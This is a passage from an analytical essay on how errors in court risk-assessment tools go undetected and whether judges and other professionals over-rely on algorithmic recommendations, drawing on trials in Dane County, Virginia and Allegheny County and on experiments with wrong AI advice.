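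A wrong weight is a systematic error, so the faulty scores it produces don't look out of place. Experience helps a reviewer notice unusual scores, but an officer who has spent years reading faulty scores has learned to see them as normal.

The table of cases needed therefore applies to random errors. An officer encounters a systematic error in every case of the affected kind, but lacks the correct figure needed to detect it. Recalculating one drug user's score with the published formula would have been enough to expose OxRec's wrong weight, but even ten thousand scores would not have exposed it without either the formula or data on outcomes.

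### Errors that cancel out in averages

An agency that does collect outcomes may start by comparing the average prediction with the overall reoffending rate. The two can be close even when many individual scores are wrong. In the simulation of OxRec, scores that were too high offset some of those that were too low. For general reoffending, the typical error was about 5.2 points, but the average score was only about 2.1 points too low. For violent reoffending, the typical error was about 0.9 points, but the average score was only about a quarter of a point too low.

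It takes about 4,000 followed-up cases to detect a shift of 2.1 percentage points around a risk of 34%, compared with 720 for a shift of five points. If the errors had cancelled out exactly, no number of cases would have revealed them in the overall average. Comparing predictions with outcomes separately for former prisoners and for everyone else would have exposed the swapped formulas, but someone would have had to think of dividing the cases that way.

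Common measures of accuracy can also hide errors. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that if fewer than 5% of arrested people reoffend, a tool that predicts that nobody will reoffend is right more than 95% of the time. A good overall result also doesn't guarantee a good prediction for each person. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova, 2021) describes how models with similar overall performance can differ markedly on individual cases. A court could replace one such model with another and give some defendants very different scores without any change in its accuracy statistics.

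### Interacting parts and learned models

As a system grows, one part can hide a fault in another. Two of OxRec's faults cancelled each other out for people who had spent less than six months in detention, so a tester who happened to test the software on such a person would have seen it apply the right formula.

A system can also fail when each of its parts works correctly on its own. The manuals for the Dutch service's three sexual-offence tools require a combined score when officers use more than one of them. The Inspectorate found no coding faults in the individual tools, but the software did not calculate the combined score, so officers had to combine the results themselves. Testing each tool separately would not have revealed the missing calculation.

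Larger systems are also harder to test thoroughly. OxRec has few enough inputs that the Inspectorate could run every possible combination of answers, about 2.9 million. Twenty more yes-or-no questions would raise that number to about three trillion. Testers of a larger system have to choose a sample of combinations, which may not include the ones that fail.

The Inspectorate could also compare the code with the published formula. A large learned model, such as a language model, has no equivalent formula to check it against. Its training process sets millions or billions of internal numbers, and nobody can look up what any one of them should be. Testers can still change one fact in a case and see whether the output changes sensibly, but they have to decide what a sensible change would be.

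A model's fault may lie in its training data, even when every line of code works as intended. Scientific American's *Algorithms Are Making Important Decisions. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* describes an experiment in which researchers trained pairs of models to judge, for example, whether an outfit broke a dress code. One model was trained on photographs that people had only described, noting details such as a short skirt, and the researchers used those descriptions to label violations. The other was trained on people's direct judgments of whether the outfit broke the code. The model trained on descriptions gave harsher verdicts. Either model on its own would have seemed to be applying the dress code, and the researchers could see the difference only because they had built both.

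The same article describes an American health-care algorithm that used past spending as a stand-in for illness. Because more money was spent on white patients, the algorithm gave them higher priority than Black patients who were equally ill. A programmer checking the software against its specification would have found nothing wrong, because the error was in the specification.

This is still mostly a future problem for risk scores, because nearly all the tools in use are simple statistical formulas. But it already affects courts that use language models to draft text.

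### Rare errors and human attention

Experiments on visual search suggest that a reviewer is less likely to recognise an error when errors are rarer. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, and the arithmetic so far has not included it. In the original study by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, which *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* summarises, people looked for a target among other objects. They missed 7% of targets when a target was present in half the trials, and 30% when one was present in only 1% of trials.

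If legal reviewers also missed 30% of errors, they would need to review about 430 cases instead of 300 for a 95% chance of catching at least one error at an error rate of 1%. Improving a system could then make its remaining errors harder to find, because reviewers would encounter fewer errors and miss a larger share of them.

The effect is well established in the laboratory. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 results from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more inclined to answer "absent", a shift of about 1.8 standard deviations. Their ability to tell targets from other objects did not change reliably. Novices and professionals, such as radiologists and airport screeners, did not clearly differ.

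People may also stop paying attention when nothing turns up. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) analysed data from 60 people who each searched 1,420 displays for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of the displays for some participants and 50% for others. After a quarter of the displays, the researchers asked participants whether they had been thinking about something else. People missed more targets when their minds had wandered, and in most of the analyses this accounted for most of the low-prevalence effect. But the researchers recorded mind wandering rather than causing it, so something else, such as tiredness, could have produced both the wandering and the misses.

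The numbers may not carry over to courts, for several reasons. Caruso and colleagues found a larger effect when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. Legal reviewers rarely get such feedback, so the laboratory figures may overstate the effect on them. Smaller studies also tended to report larger effects, a possible sign that journals favoured striking results. Fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible results came with usable data.

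Some experiments have found the reverse. People who sort items one at a time without feedback may widen a category as its clear examples become rarer. Checking a score may be more like this kind of judgement than like looking for a letter on a screen, so a reviewer asked to flag "unreasonable" scores could start flagging borderline ones as clearly unreasonable ones become rarer.

The more basic difference is that the target in a search experiment is visible. Some errors are also visible, such as a stranger's conviction in a criminal record or a citation to a case that a legal database does not contain, but OxRec's swapped formulas were not.

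Long stretches of checking might also tire reviewers. During the Second World War, radar operators detected fewer aircraft and submarines after 30 to 45 minutes of duty. The psychologist Norman Mackworth then had Royal Air Force observers watch a clock hand for two hours and report when it jumped two positions instead of one. Their performance dropped after half an hour. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement, and it led to rules on breaks in jobs such as airport screening.

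*Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024), a large study of real work, did not find the decline. It followed 360 specialists who examined the mammograms of 1,069,566 women in England. The specialists detected cancer about as well after 200 women's images as at the start of a session, and they raised fewer false alarms, recalling 4.66% of women for further tests at the start and 3.24% by the 200th. An earlier Norwegian study did find that cancer detection fell, by about 5% in relative terms over the first 100 cases of a session, while false alarms fell by more.

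The English specialists chose their own pace and breaks, as a judge reading in chambers usually can. An officer with a queue of reports due that afternoon has less freedom. The specialists' only task was to look for cancer, whereas a judge has to check the software on top of deciding the case, and that checking can slip without anyone noticing. The study is a good reason not to assume that legal reviewers get worse with each hour of work, but it is weaker evidence that they check well in the first place.

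### Does scale make errors easier to find?

In one respect, a large central system is easier to check than the people who use it. D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, notes that testers can rerun an algorithm on old cases and usually know exactly which facts it used. A human decision-maker cannot decide the same case afresh and may have relied on impressions that nobody recorded. If several hundred officers each overestimated risk in their own way, an inspector would have no code to read and could not fix the problem with a single correction.

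The service could repair OxRec's swapped formulas for every later user at once, whereas retraining hundreds of officers would have taken far longer and produced less consistent results. But until someone corrects a central fault, it affects every case of the relevant kind, and OxRec's fault lasted seven years.

How much scale helps also depends on the kind of error. Copying mistakes are the easiest to detect, because a tester can compare the software with the formula on the first day, without waiting for reoffending data. If the formula suits Swedish prisoners better than Dutch suspects, only outcomes can reveal the mismatch. The agency's large caseload helps it detect this kind of error, although it still has to wait for the results.

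More data helps least with defendants who are detained. They appear in court because they are in jail, so another million of their records would not show what they would have done if released. Lakkaraju and colleagues use the fact that some judges release more people than others, so a lenient judge's cases can supply outcomes that would be missing if a strict judge had detained the defendants. Even the most lenient judge detains some defendants, and a court could discover that their scores were too high only by releasing some of them.

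## Do judges rely too much on risk scores?

A judge can agree with a risk tool without having seen its advice, so agreement does not by itself show that the judge relies on the tool. In the Dane County trial of the Public Safety Assessment, a judge's bail decisions matched the tool's recommendation in 69.9% of the hearings where the court had withheld that recommendation.

Two comparisons are more informative. The first compares decisions made with the score to decisions made without it in similar cases, which shows how much the score changes judges' decisions. The second compares how often judges follow the score when it is wrong with how often they follow it when it is right. A judge who defers to the score in a fifth of disagreements is not relying on it too much if the score was right in most of those cases.

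Field studies have mostly made the first comparison. The second is harder because a person's true risk is unknown, and researchers can't observe what detained people would have done if released.

### The Dane County trial

The trial ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019 and was the first to use random assignment in a working court to test how a risk score affects judges. The assessment includes separate scores from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court and the risk of a new crime, plus a warning flag for violent crime. A formula combines these with local policy to produce a recommendation. The judge, locally called a commissioner, then chooses between a signature bond, which releases the person on a signed promise to return, and cash bail, which the person must deposit to be released.

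*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes how a court clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived. For even-numbered cases, staff gave the judge a printout of the scores, the recommendation and the record behind them. For odd-numbered cases, they calculated the scores but withheld them. In both groups, the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and the lawyers sometimes added details about the person's work, family or record. The two groups of defendants had similar backgrounds, so a consistent difference in decisions would have to come from the printout. The printout could have influenced decisions through the lawyers' arguments as well as the judge's own reading, because the lawyers also had access to the scores.

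Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed interim data on 1,891 people, about 40% of the cases in the trial. Their counts give these results:

| | Score withheld (943 cases) | Score shown (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Judge set cash bail when the tool recommended it | 43.3% | 51.6% |
| Judge set cash bail when the tool recommended a signature bond | 14.9% | 11.4% |
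| Judge set cash bail, all cases | 25.2% | 25.6% |

Seeing the tool's recommendation raised the judge's agreement with it by 5.6 percentage points, with a margin of error of about four points either way. Without the recommendation, the judge disagreed with the tool in 30.1% of cases, so seeing it reduced disagreements by a little under a fifth. Given the margin of error, the true reduction could be between about 6% and 32%.

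About the same number of people faced cash bail in each group, and the judge happened to grant 705 signature bonds in both. A court that compared only these totals would have concluded that the printout had no effect, but it probably made cash bail more likely for some people and less likely for others.

The researchers also examined mistakes, defined by what the person would have done on a signature bond. Setting cash bail for someone who would have stayed out of trouble is a false positive, and granting a signature bond to someone who then gets into trouble is a false negative. Showing the judge the score did not significantly change the rate of either, whether "trouble" meant a missed court date, a new crime or a violent crime. It also made no significant difference for men, women, white defendants or non-white defendants when each group was analyzed separately. Imai and colleagues had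 found what they called only suggestive evidence in the same trial that the score made the judge more lenient with women and stricter with men whom the tool rated risky.

Ben-Michael and colleagues estimated what would have happened if the court had always followed the tool. No hearing in the trial worked that way, so they could calculate only a range of possible results, but it was narrow enough to show that the tool alone would have imposed needless cash bail more often than the judge did. For violent crime, it would also have made more mistakes overall. The researchers then varied how bad they considered a needless bail order relative to a mistaken release, from a hundredth as bad to a hundred times as bad, and the evidence never favoured the tool. Llama 3, an open language model from 2024 that is far weaker than today's, was also harsher than the judge when given the same facts.

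The tool probably performed poorly partly because of the thresholds its designers and the county chose for recommending cash bail. It recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, while the judge working without it imposed bail in 25%.

### What the full data added

The interim analysis suggested that the score had little effect on judges' decisions. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) summarises the final report to the county, which found modest but statistically significant shifts towards the recommendations. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for new crime, 58% received a signature bond when the court withheld the score and 45% when it supplied it. Most of the difference was a shift to bail of $500 or less.

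These shifts produced no measurable benefit. About 28% of people in the group with scores committed a new crime before their case ended, compared with 27% in the group without scores. Missed court dates, violent crime, days in jail and racial disparities did not differ significantly between the groups either.

One likely reason is that the tool sorted people poorly in Dane County, where the share who missed court rose only slightly from the lowest scores to the highest. Another likely reason is that bail had little effect on defendants' behavior. The researchers estimated that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave on a signature bond but behave if they had to pay a small sum.

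The final report describes the outcome as no benefit and no harm, which seems a little generous. If the score was a poor predictor of risk, roughly 13 in every 100 people with a score of 5 had to find money for bail because of weak evidence, and the report's outcomes did not include how this affected them. This is the closest the trial comes to showing a sign of over-reliance, since the score influenced decisions more than its accuracy justified. But the judge had no obvious way to know the score was weak. The weakness became apparent only after researchers had followed thousands of cases for two years, and the comparison is imperfect because it leaves out people who were never released from jail.

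### Sentencing in Virginia

Judges in Virginia rejected most of a risk tool's recommendations for leniency but still responded strongly to it. In July 2002, the state's courts began scoring people convicted of drug, theft or fraud offences who faced jail or prison under the sentencing guidelines. If the score fell below a cut-off, a ticked box on the front of the sentencing papers recommended either an alternative such as probation or a shorter jail term instead of prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) found that judges followed this recommendation only 44% of the time.

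Risk scores appear to have influenced sentences, although the 44% figure alone suggests that judges were considerably independent. The two economists also compared people whose scores fell just below the cut-off with people just above it. A difference of a point or so is weak evidence about a person, but it determines whether the box is ticked. Those just below were six percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. A separate tool for sex offences instead raised the top of the recommended range by half for people who passed its first cut-off, and they received sentences about 34% longer than people just short of it.

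This is probably the most important result in the field research for understanding small errors. A wrong weight that moved someone one point across the cutoff could have lengthened that person's sentence by about a fifth, even though judges ignored the tool more often than they followed it.

Stevenson and Doleac acknowledge that referring only to "judges" is a simplification. Nearly nine in ten felony convictions in Virginia came from guilty pleas, and the score was available while the lawyers negotiated, so some of the reliance on it may have come from prosecutors.

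The tool did not achieve what the state wanted. Incarceration of non-violent offenders stayed level, because judges became harsher towards people without a tick as they became more lenient towards people with one. There was no robust fall in reoffending. Judges also appeared to use the scores less over time, which the researchers took as a sign that judges did not find them useful. One judge said in an interview, "I also don't go to psychics." In a statewide survey, about half the judges always or almost always considered the score, and 38% relied mainly on their own experience.

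Many of the overrides had little to do with predicting crime. The tool added 13 points for being under 30, compared with nine for five or more previous spells in jail or prison. Courts have long treated youth as a reason for mercy, and at the same score and recommended sentence, judges were six to seven percentage points more likely to show leniency to defendants under 23. The tool still raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by four percentage points relative to older defendants, but the increase would have been 15 points if judges had always followed its recommendations. In the 2024 version of the study, the researchers again concluded that judges were pursuing their own aims. Such overrides are therefore not evidence that judges found errors in the scores or made errors themselves.

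Other overrides are harder to defend. Among people with high scores, black defendants were about three percentage points less likely to receive leniency than white defendants with similar scores and guidelines. The researchers also built their own risk estimate and checked whether judges tended to depart from the official score when the two estimates differed. They found no sign that judges did so, or that they were identifying the people the tool had scored wrongly. This test was limited because the second estimate used court records much like those behind the first, so it could not capture what a judge noticed in the courtroom.

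### Which overrides are improvements?

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied bail decisions in a large American city where chance largely decided which judge heard each case. The judges therefore faced similar mixes of defendants, and differences in their results reflected their own choices. When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than it would have done, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The remaining 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

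According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the study covered 62 judges, so the successful group was about six people. These judges seem to have made better use of facts that the algorithm lacked. They were less likely to release defendants whose cases had aggravating circumstances or involved violence against an adult. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which was not a particularly good predictor of later misconduct.

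The study appears to show the opposite of automation bias, since most judges would have done better to defer more often. It also makes frequent overrides less reassuring. Suppose two judges each reject 30% of the recommendations they receive, and each receives 100 that are wrong. A judge who can recognise mistakes will reject most of those 100, while one who overrides at random will accept about 70 of them, the same share as for correct recommendations. The second judge provides much less protection against errors, despite having the same override rate.

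The result seems to conflict with the Dane County study, where the judge did better than the tool. But the two studies used different courts, tools and measures of success, and the Dane County tool recommended bail far more often than the judge thought necessary. Judges could be right to resist one tool and wrong to resist another, but neither study offers much evidence that an ordinary judge can tell which tools to resist.

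### Recommendations and blame

Kentucky judges already had defendants' risk scores when, in June 2011, the state began to add an explicit recommendation of lenient bail, but only for defendants who scored below a cut-off. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* found that this increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. The risk prediction itself had not changed, so the recommendation must have influenced judges in some way other than by informing them about risk.

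Albright's explanation is that if a released defendant commits a crime, a judge who followed a recommendation can deflect blame by pointing to it, while a judge who went against it has no such defence. There is some support for this in Virginia, where sentences for rape fell by about 24% after a risk tool for sex offences was introduced, even though the tool could only authorise longer sentences. Several judges told Stevenson and Doleac that they felt safer being lenient when they could cite a low score.

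Elections seem to have a similar effect in the other direction. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, report that bail judges facing a contested partisan election became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. The judges returned to normal soon afterwards, and defendants' misconduct hardly changed. Judges had more to lose by ignoring the algorithm in those few weeks, even though it was no more accurate than before.

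A judge may doubt a risk score and follow it anyway to protect themselves. This is reliance, but it differs from what happened in the cockpit experiments, where people accepted an aid's output because checking it took effort. Training such a judge to understand the tool's error rate would probably not help much.

Advice from a person might have the same effect. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 1975 study in which judges claimed to weigh many factors when setting bail but appeared to rely almost exclusively on the prosecutor's recommendation. None of the field studies gave judges the same advice from a person and from a computer, so we can't tell from them how much of the effect is specifically automation bias.

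### Does the evidence rule out over-reliance?

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi reviewed this research in 2026 and concluded that it "does not suggest over-reliance". Judges often override the tools, and the effects on bail and sentencing are modest at most. The Dane County trial found no change in errors, and in Virginia the influence of the scores faded. The reviewers think this should ease lawyers' fears that risk tools cause automation bias.

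No good field study has found that judges approve whatever a risk tool recommends. But the broader conclusion that judges don't rely too much on risk scores goes beyond the evidence in several ways.

The review misreports the trial's agreement rate. It says judges who saw the recommendations followed them 70% of the time, but the trial found a rate of 75.5% for those hearings and 70% for hearings where the judge did not see the recommendations. The error makes little difference to the estimate of how often the judge deferred, but it shows how easily even specialists can mistake agreement for influence.

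The unchanged error rate is also weaker evidence than it looks. When a yes-or-no recommendation and a yes-or-no decision differ, exactly one of them is right under the trial's definition. Agreement rose by 5.6 percentage points among 948 cases, so the printout changed at least about 53 decisions. If 27 of those changes corrected a mistake and 26 introduced one, the error rate would hardly change, even though the judge followed wrong advice 26 times. The real split is unknown. The trial would show an average effect near zero whether the judge ignored bad advice or followed good and bad advice about equally often.

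Those two groups of decisions would involve different defendants, so someone who had to post bail because of a wrong recommendation would gain nothing when another defendant happened to avoid it.

None of the studies looked at scores with a known fault. They compared recommendations with what defendants later did, or with another estimate of risk. A court could pass all of these tests and still miss a swapped formula like the one that affected OxRec, because a judge who normally gives a score modest weight will give a miscalculated score the same weight. The Virginia comparison shows that even modest weight can be enough to change a sentence.

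The range of tools and courts is also narrow. The reviewers acknowledge that high-quality studies cover only a few instruments, nearly all American. They searched selectively, not exhaustively, for work in English, mainly from 2010 to 2025. Most of the tools are short checklists that produce a number or a ticked box. A judge who finds a number on a form easy to dismiss may respond differently to a fluent paragraph that gives reasons, but the risk-score research offers almost no evidence on this.

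Whether the effect is modest depends on the study. The reviewers cite an earlier analysis by Viljoen and colleagues that pooled 22 observational studies and found that the odds of incarceration were 37% lower with risk tools than without them. But more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, so much of the difference may be due to other reforms that courts introduced at the same time.

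The fading influence of risk scores on judges is the most reassuring item on the list, though the evidence comes from one state and a tool that dates from 2002. It suggests that judges do not inevitably become dependent on the scores, but not that they learned to tell good scores from bad ones. A judge who stops reading the scores will miss the correct warnings along with the false ones.

The evidence suggests that judges give risk scores limited weight on average, but researchers have seen little sign that judges give less weight to the scores that deserve less. The second point matters more for catching errors.

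### How a trial can change the judge

Even the average effect may depend on how researchers set up the trial. The usual analysis assumes that a score in one case doesn't affect the judge's decision in the next. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) argues that this is unrealistic, because the same person decides all the cases and forms habits along the way. The paper focuses on Dane County, where one judge saw scores in only half of the hearings.

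People like to be consistent, so a judge who gets a risk score at every other hearing may settle into a routine that works without one and keep to it even when a score is provided. Raji and Liu describe this with a simple rule: the judge ignores the tool until scores have accompanied more than a certain share of past cases, and after that follows it every time. If the threshold is 60%, a trial that supplies scores at half the hearings would find no effect. If the court then supplied them at every hearing, the same judge would follow every recommendation. Real judges are surely less mechanical, but the example shows how a trial could miss over-reliance that appears only in daily use.

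A judge might also notice from the printouts that the tool gives great weight to missed court dates, and start doing the same in cases without a score. Decisions with and without scores would then look more alike, and the trial would understate the tool's influence.

A trial could also overstate how much risk scores influence judges. Judges may have a limited capacity to act on warnings, so each "high risk" label may have less effect as the number of labels grows. Expanding the use of scores from half the hearings to all of them would roughly double the number of warnings, and judges might respond to each one less than they did during the trial. Lowering the cut-off for "high risk" could have the same effect, because it would flag more people among the same defendants.

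In Raji and Liu's model, a judge who sees the tool make a mistake becomes less willing to follow it. Bail courts mostly learn of scores that were too low, so judges may lose trust in low scores while continuing to trust high ones, regardless of which are more accurate.

These mathematical models draw on psychology. Raji and Liu tested them by simulation on the Dane County data, not by watching judges. Changing the design in the simulation changed the simulated judge's decisions and the estimated effect of the tool. The size of the distortion in the real trial is unknown.

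A court system could test whether judges follow a risk tool more readily when they see its scores more often. It could randomly assign judges to receive scores in a quarter, three-quarters or all of their cases, and then choose at random which of each judge's cases include a score. Economists already use this two-stage design to study job-seekers. They randomly assign places to different levels of a programme, then choose at random who takes part within each place. Dane County's trial could not have used this design because it had only one judge.

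## Do people notice when a recommendation is wrong?

In the Dane County trial, researchers could not tell which individual recommendations were wrong. In other studies, researchers could tell, either because a fault was discovered and they recalculated the correct output, or because they planted the wrong advice themselves. Very little of this work involves judges, and most of it comes from child welfare, schools and hospitals. Its value for courts therefore depends on whether a judge would have the same chance to spot the mistake.

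### A faulty score in Allegheny County

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, runs a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect. Its staff decide whether to "screen in" a report, which sends a social worker to the family, or to close it without a visit. In August 2016 the county began giving them a risk score from 1 to 20. Two statistical models estimate each child's chance of being placed in care outside the home and of being the subject of another call, and staff see the highest score for any child in the case. If a child's score for out-of-home care reaches 18, the software labels the report a "mandatory screen-in", although staff can still close it if a supervisor agrees.

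The models relied on family histories that the software fetched from county databases in real time. Some lookups wrongly returned zero, so a family with several earlier reports could be scored as if it had none. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) treated these errors as a natural experiment, meaning a comparison made possible by unplanned events. They recalculated each score from the corrected data and compared it with the score that staff had seen. Most pairs were identical or close. Some differences had causes other than the lookup errors, such as a file that had changed since the call because the county now suspected a different adult.

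The researchers studied 11,802 reports, leaving out those that staff had no choice about, such as reports alleging sexual abuse. As in the Inspectorate's simulation of OxRec, "correct" means the score that the models should have produced, not the child's real risk.

Staff clearly used the tool. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after its launch, but they chose different ones. Among reports that deserved the mandatory label under the correct calculation, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%. They did not follow the wrong scores as readily as the right ones, though:

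| Reports | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| Displayed score of 11 to 15, correct score higher | Almost 60% |
| Displayed score of 11 to 15, correct score the same or lower | About 30% |
| All reports displayed as mandatory | 66% |
| Reports displayed as mandatory by mistake | 57% |

Staff did best when the displayed score was too low. They investigated reports that should have had the mandatory label about equally often whatever score they saw, even when the displayed score for out-of-home care was more than 12 points too low. Social workers' later findings support those decisions. Among investigated families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the rest.

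Staff pushed back less on scores that were too high. More than half of the families mistakenly given a mandatory label still got a visit. Many of these families probably had high correct scores, so the label did not cause all of those visits. But below the highest range of scores, staff treated overestimated cases much like correctly scored ones.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think several features of the job helped. Staff heard the call, which gave them information the models lacked. They could also see the true history in the county records that the software had misread. They had done the work before the tool existed, so they knew how to read those records, which new recruits might not have learned to do. The tool also gave only a number, without the facts behind it. Listing those facts might have exposed the false zeros, or might have persuaded staff that they didn't need to open the records.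 The researchers could not test any of these explanations because they were studying past decisions.

Their results are also weaker evidence that staff notice errors than they first appear. A staff member who never suspects a fault, and simply weighs the call and the records alongside the score, will investigate more of the families whose risk was underestimated, because those families' records look worse. The pattern in the table could therefore arise without anyone recognising a wrong score. The researchers suggest that staff might have detected the fault if they had seen the inputs, which implies that staff didn't detect it.

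Independent information protected many of the families whether or not anyone knew that the score was wrong. But it didn't fix the software, and it worked because the error involved facts that staff could look up. Staff could not have detected OxRec's swapped formulas from an interview or a case file.

The closest evidence on judges comes from Maryland, where people miscalculated some recommended sentences. For violent offences, judges tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly low and discount those that were mistakenly high, according to De-Arteaga and colleagues' summary of the research. Staff in Allegheny County showed roughly the reverse pattern, as they were better at resisting scores that were too low. People seem to question advice more readily when following it would lead to the mistake they most want to avoid, which for a hotline worker is missing an abused child. This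 explanation fits both places, but neither study tested it.

### Does it matter that the advice comes from a machine?

The Allegheny staff might have treated a colleague's faulty estimate the same way. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc compared how people respond to algorithms and human experts in three experiments in the Netherlands. In the first, 605 people considered a prediction about teachers' performance that conflicted with other evidence about the same teachers. Some learned that an algorithm had made the prediction, and others that a human expert had. The two groups followed it about equally often. Participants in the second experiment (904 people) and the third (1,345 civil servants) also showed no general preference for the algorithm.

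This is evidence against one version of automation bias, in which people defer to a machine because it is a machine. It is weaker evidence that people resist bad advice, since they could defer too much to both advisers. The participants also had conflicting evidence, and the prediction was not known to be wrong, so following it was not necessarily a mistake.

The second experiment tested for selective adherence, or following advice when it fits a stereotype and ignoring it when it doesn't. The researchers varied the teachers' ethnic background. Participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance when it concerned a teacher from a negatively stereotyped minority, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. In a court, a reviewer with this habit would catch some errors and accept others, depending on whom they affected.

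Only the second experiment supports selective adherence. The third tested for it among the civil servants and did not find it. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that these civil servants may have been unusually alert to discrimination, because the experiment followed soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results. Civil servants may also be less prone to selective adherence in general, or the earlier result may have been a fluke. One positive and one negative result are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

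In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave people plainly wrong advice and varied only the stated source. The experiment, which concerns school grading rather than law, was preregistered, meaning that they filed their plan in a public registry. Each of 1,339 teachers in Greece saw a pupil's exercise with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10 and a list stating which of the five answers were right. For some teachers, four answers were right, so the fair mark was 8 and the suggestion was too harsh. For the others, only one was right, so the fair mark was 2 and the suggestion was too lenient. Teachers were told at random that either a colleague or an AI system had proposed the 5, and then entered a mark.

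A teacher who left the 5 in place would be three points off. With the harsh suggestion, teachers were off by an average of 1.39 points if they thought it came from a colleague and 1.59 if they thought it came from an AI. The difference is 0.20 points, or 14% of the average error under the human label. After adjusting for factors such as the teachers' subject and region, the estimated effect of the AI label was 0.30 points, or 22%. With the lenient suggestion, the label made no significant difference.

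The AI label increased the error somewhat in one direction, but most of the error was there without it. Even when teachers thought a colleague had suggested the mark, they were well over a point off on a task they could solve by counting the right answers and doubling the total. Anchoring on the 5 could account for much of this, but some teachers may also have disagreed about what the exercise deserved. The experiment can't separate these two explanations because no group graded without a suggestion.

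Goulas and colleagues argue that an AI label protected harsh marks but not lenient ones because teachers took harshness as a sign of competence, and that the AI's perceived ability explains about 73% of the label's effect. This explanation is shaky because teachers rated ability after they had chosen a mark, so their ratings may partly justify what they had already done. On average, they also rated the human grader as more able than the AI in both versions of the experiment. Harshness narrowed that gap but didn't reverse it, so it is hard to see how superior ability could have made the AI's mark more persuasive.

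If the pattern holds in law, it would be worrying for defendants, because judges would let a harsh error stand more often when it came from a risk tool than when it came from a probation officer. But a teacher giving a mark of 5 doesn't have to consider whether the pupil will go on to hurt someone, as a judge does with a defendant, and the Maryland judges were more sceptical of recommendations that were too severe. The teachers' result is a good reason to test harsh and lenient errors separately in courts, but it does not yet show what those tests would find.

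### Wrong advice from a language model

A language model can give convincing reasons for a wrong recommendation. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested whether training protects professionals from being misled. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six fictitious cases. They could consult ChatGPT (running GPT-4o, a model from 2024), and about 70% did. The researchers inserted clinically significant errors into the suggestions for one group and gave the other group suggestions without errors.

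The errors appeared in three of the six cases. According to Patel's account of the trial in a healthcare newsletter, diagnostic reasoning scores averaged 73.3% in the group that received the errors and 84.9% in the other group. If the wrong advice lowered scores only in those three cases, it lowered them by about 23 points.

Part of that loss reflects help the comparison group received, since it had correct suggestions in all six cases. A third group without any AI would have shown whether the misled physicians did worse than they would have done alone. Still, 20 hours of training, optional use and freedom to reject the advice did not make the errors harmless. Courts that rely on a short training course and a reminder that the judge decides have less protection than these physicians had.

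### Evidence, expertise and time

The rate at which people catch errors differs across these studies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of risks from advanced AI, concludes that automation bias seems to vary in strength with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

Independent information helped most in Allegheny County, where staff could get the facts separately. It helped less in Greece, although the teachers had everything they needed on the same page. One difference is that the Allegheny staff had to listen to the call and deal with the report whatever the score was, while a teacher could enter a plausible mark without adding anything up. People are probably better protected from wrong recommendations by evidence they must use to do their job than by evidence they would consult only to check the machine. A judge who has to hear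 both lawyers before ruling is in a similar position to the Allegheny staff, while a judge who receives a summary of a long file is closer to the Greek teachers.

Reviewers also need to know enough to judge the information in front of them. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) tested nonprofit caseworkers in Los Angeles on difficult but realistic questions about benefits such as food stamps. Caseworkers who saw no chatbot suggestions answered 49% correctly. On the questions they got wrong, they would have had little basis for rejecting a chatbot's wrong answer, however carefully they read it.

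The evidence on whether expertise reduces automation bias is mixed. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Five of the nine used online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly and had no stake in tasks such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies in which experts did tasks from their own work found much weaker bias or none. This is encouraging for courts, and it casts doubt on experiments that pay members of the public to act as judges.

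But Dratsch and colleagues found a large effect among radiologists doing a task very close to their ordinary work. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Ratings correct when the suggestion was right | Ratings correct when the suggestion was wrong |
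|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

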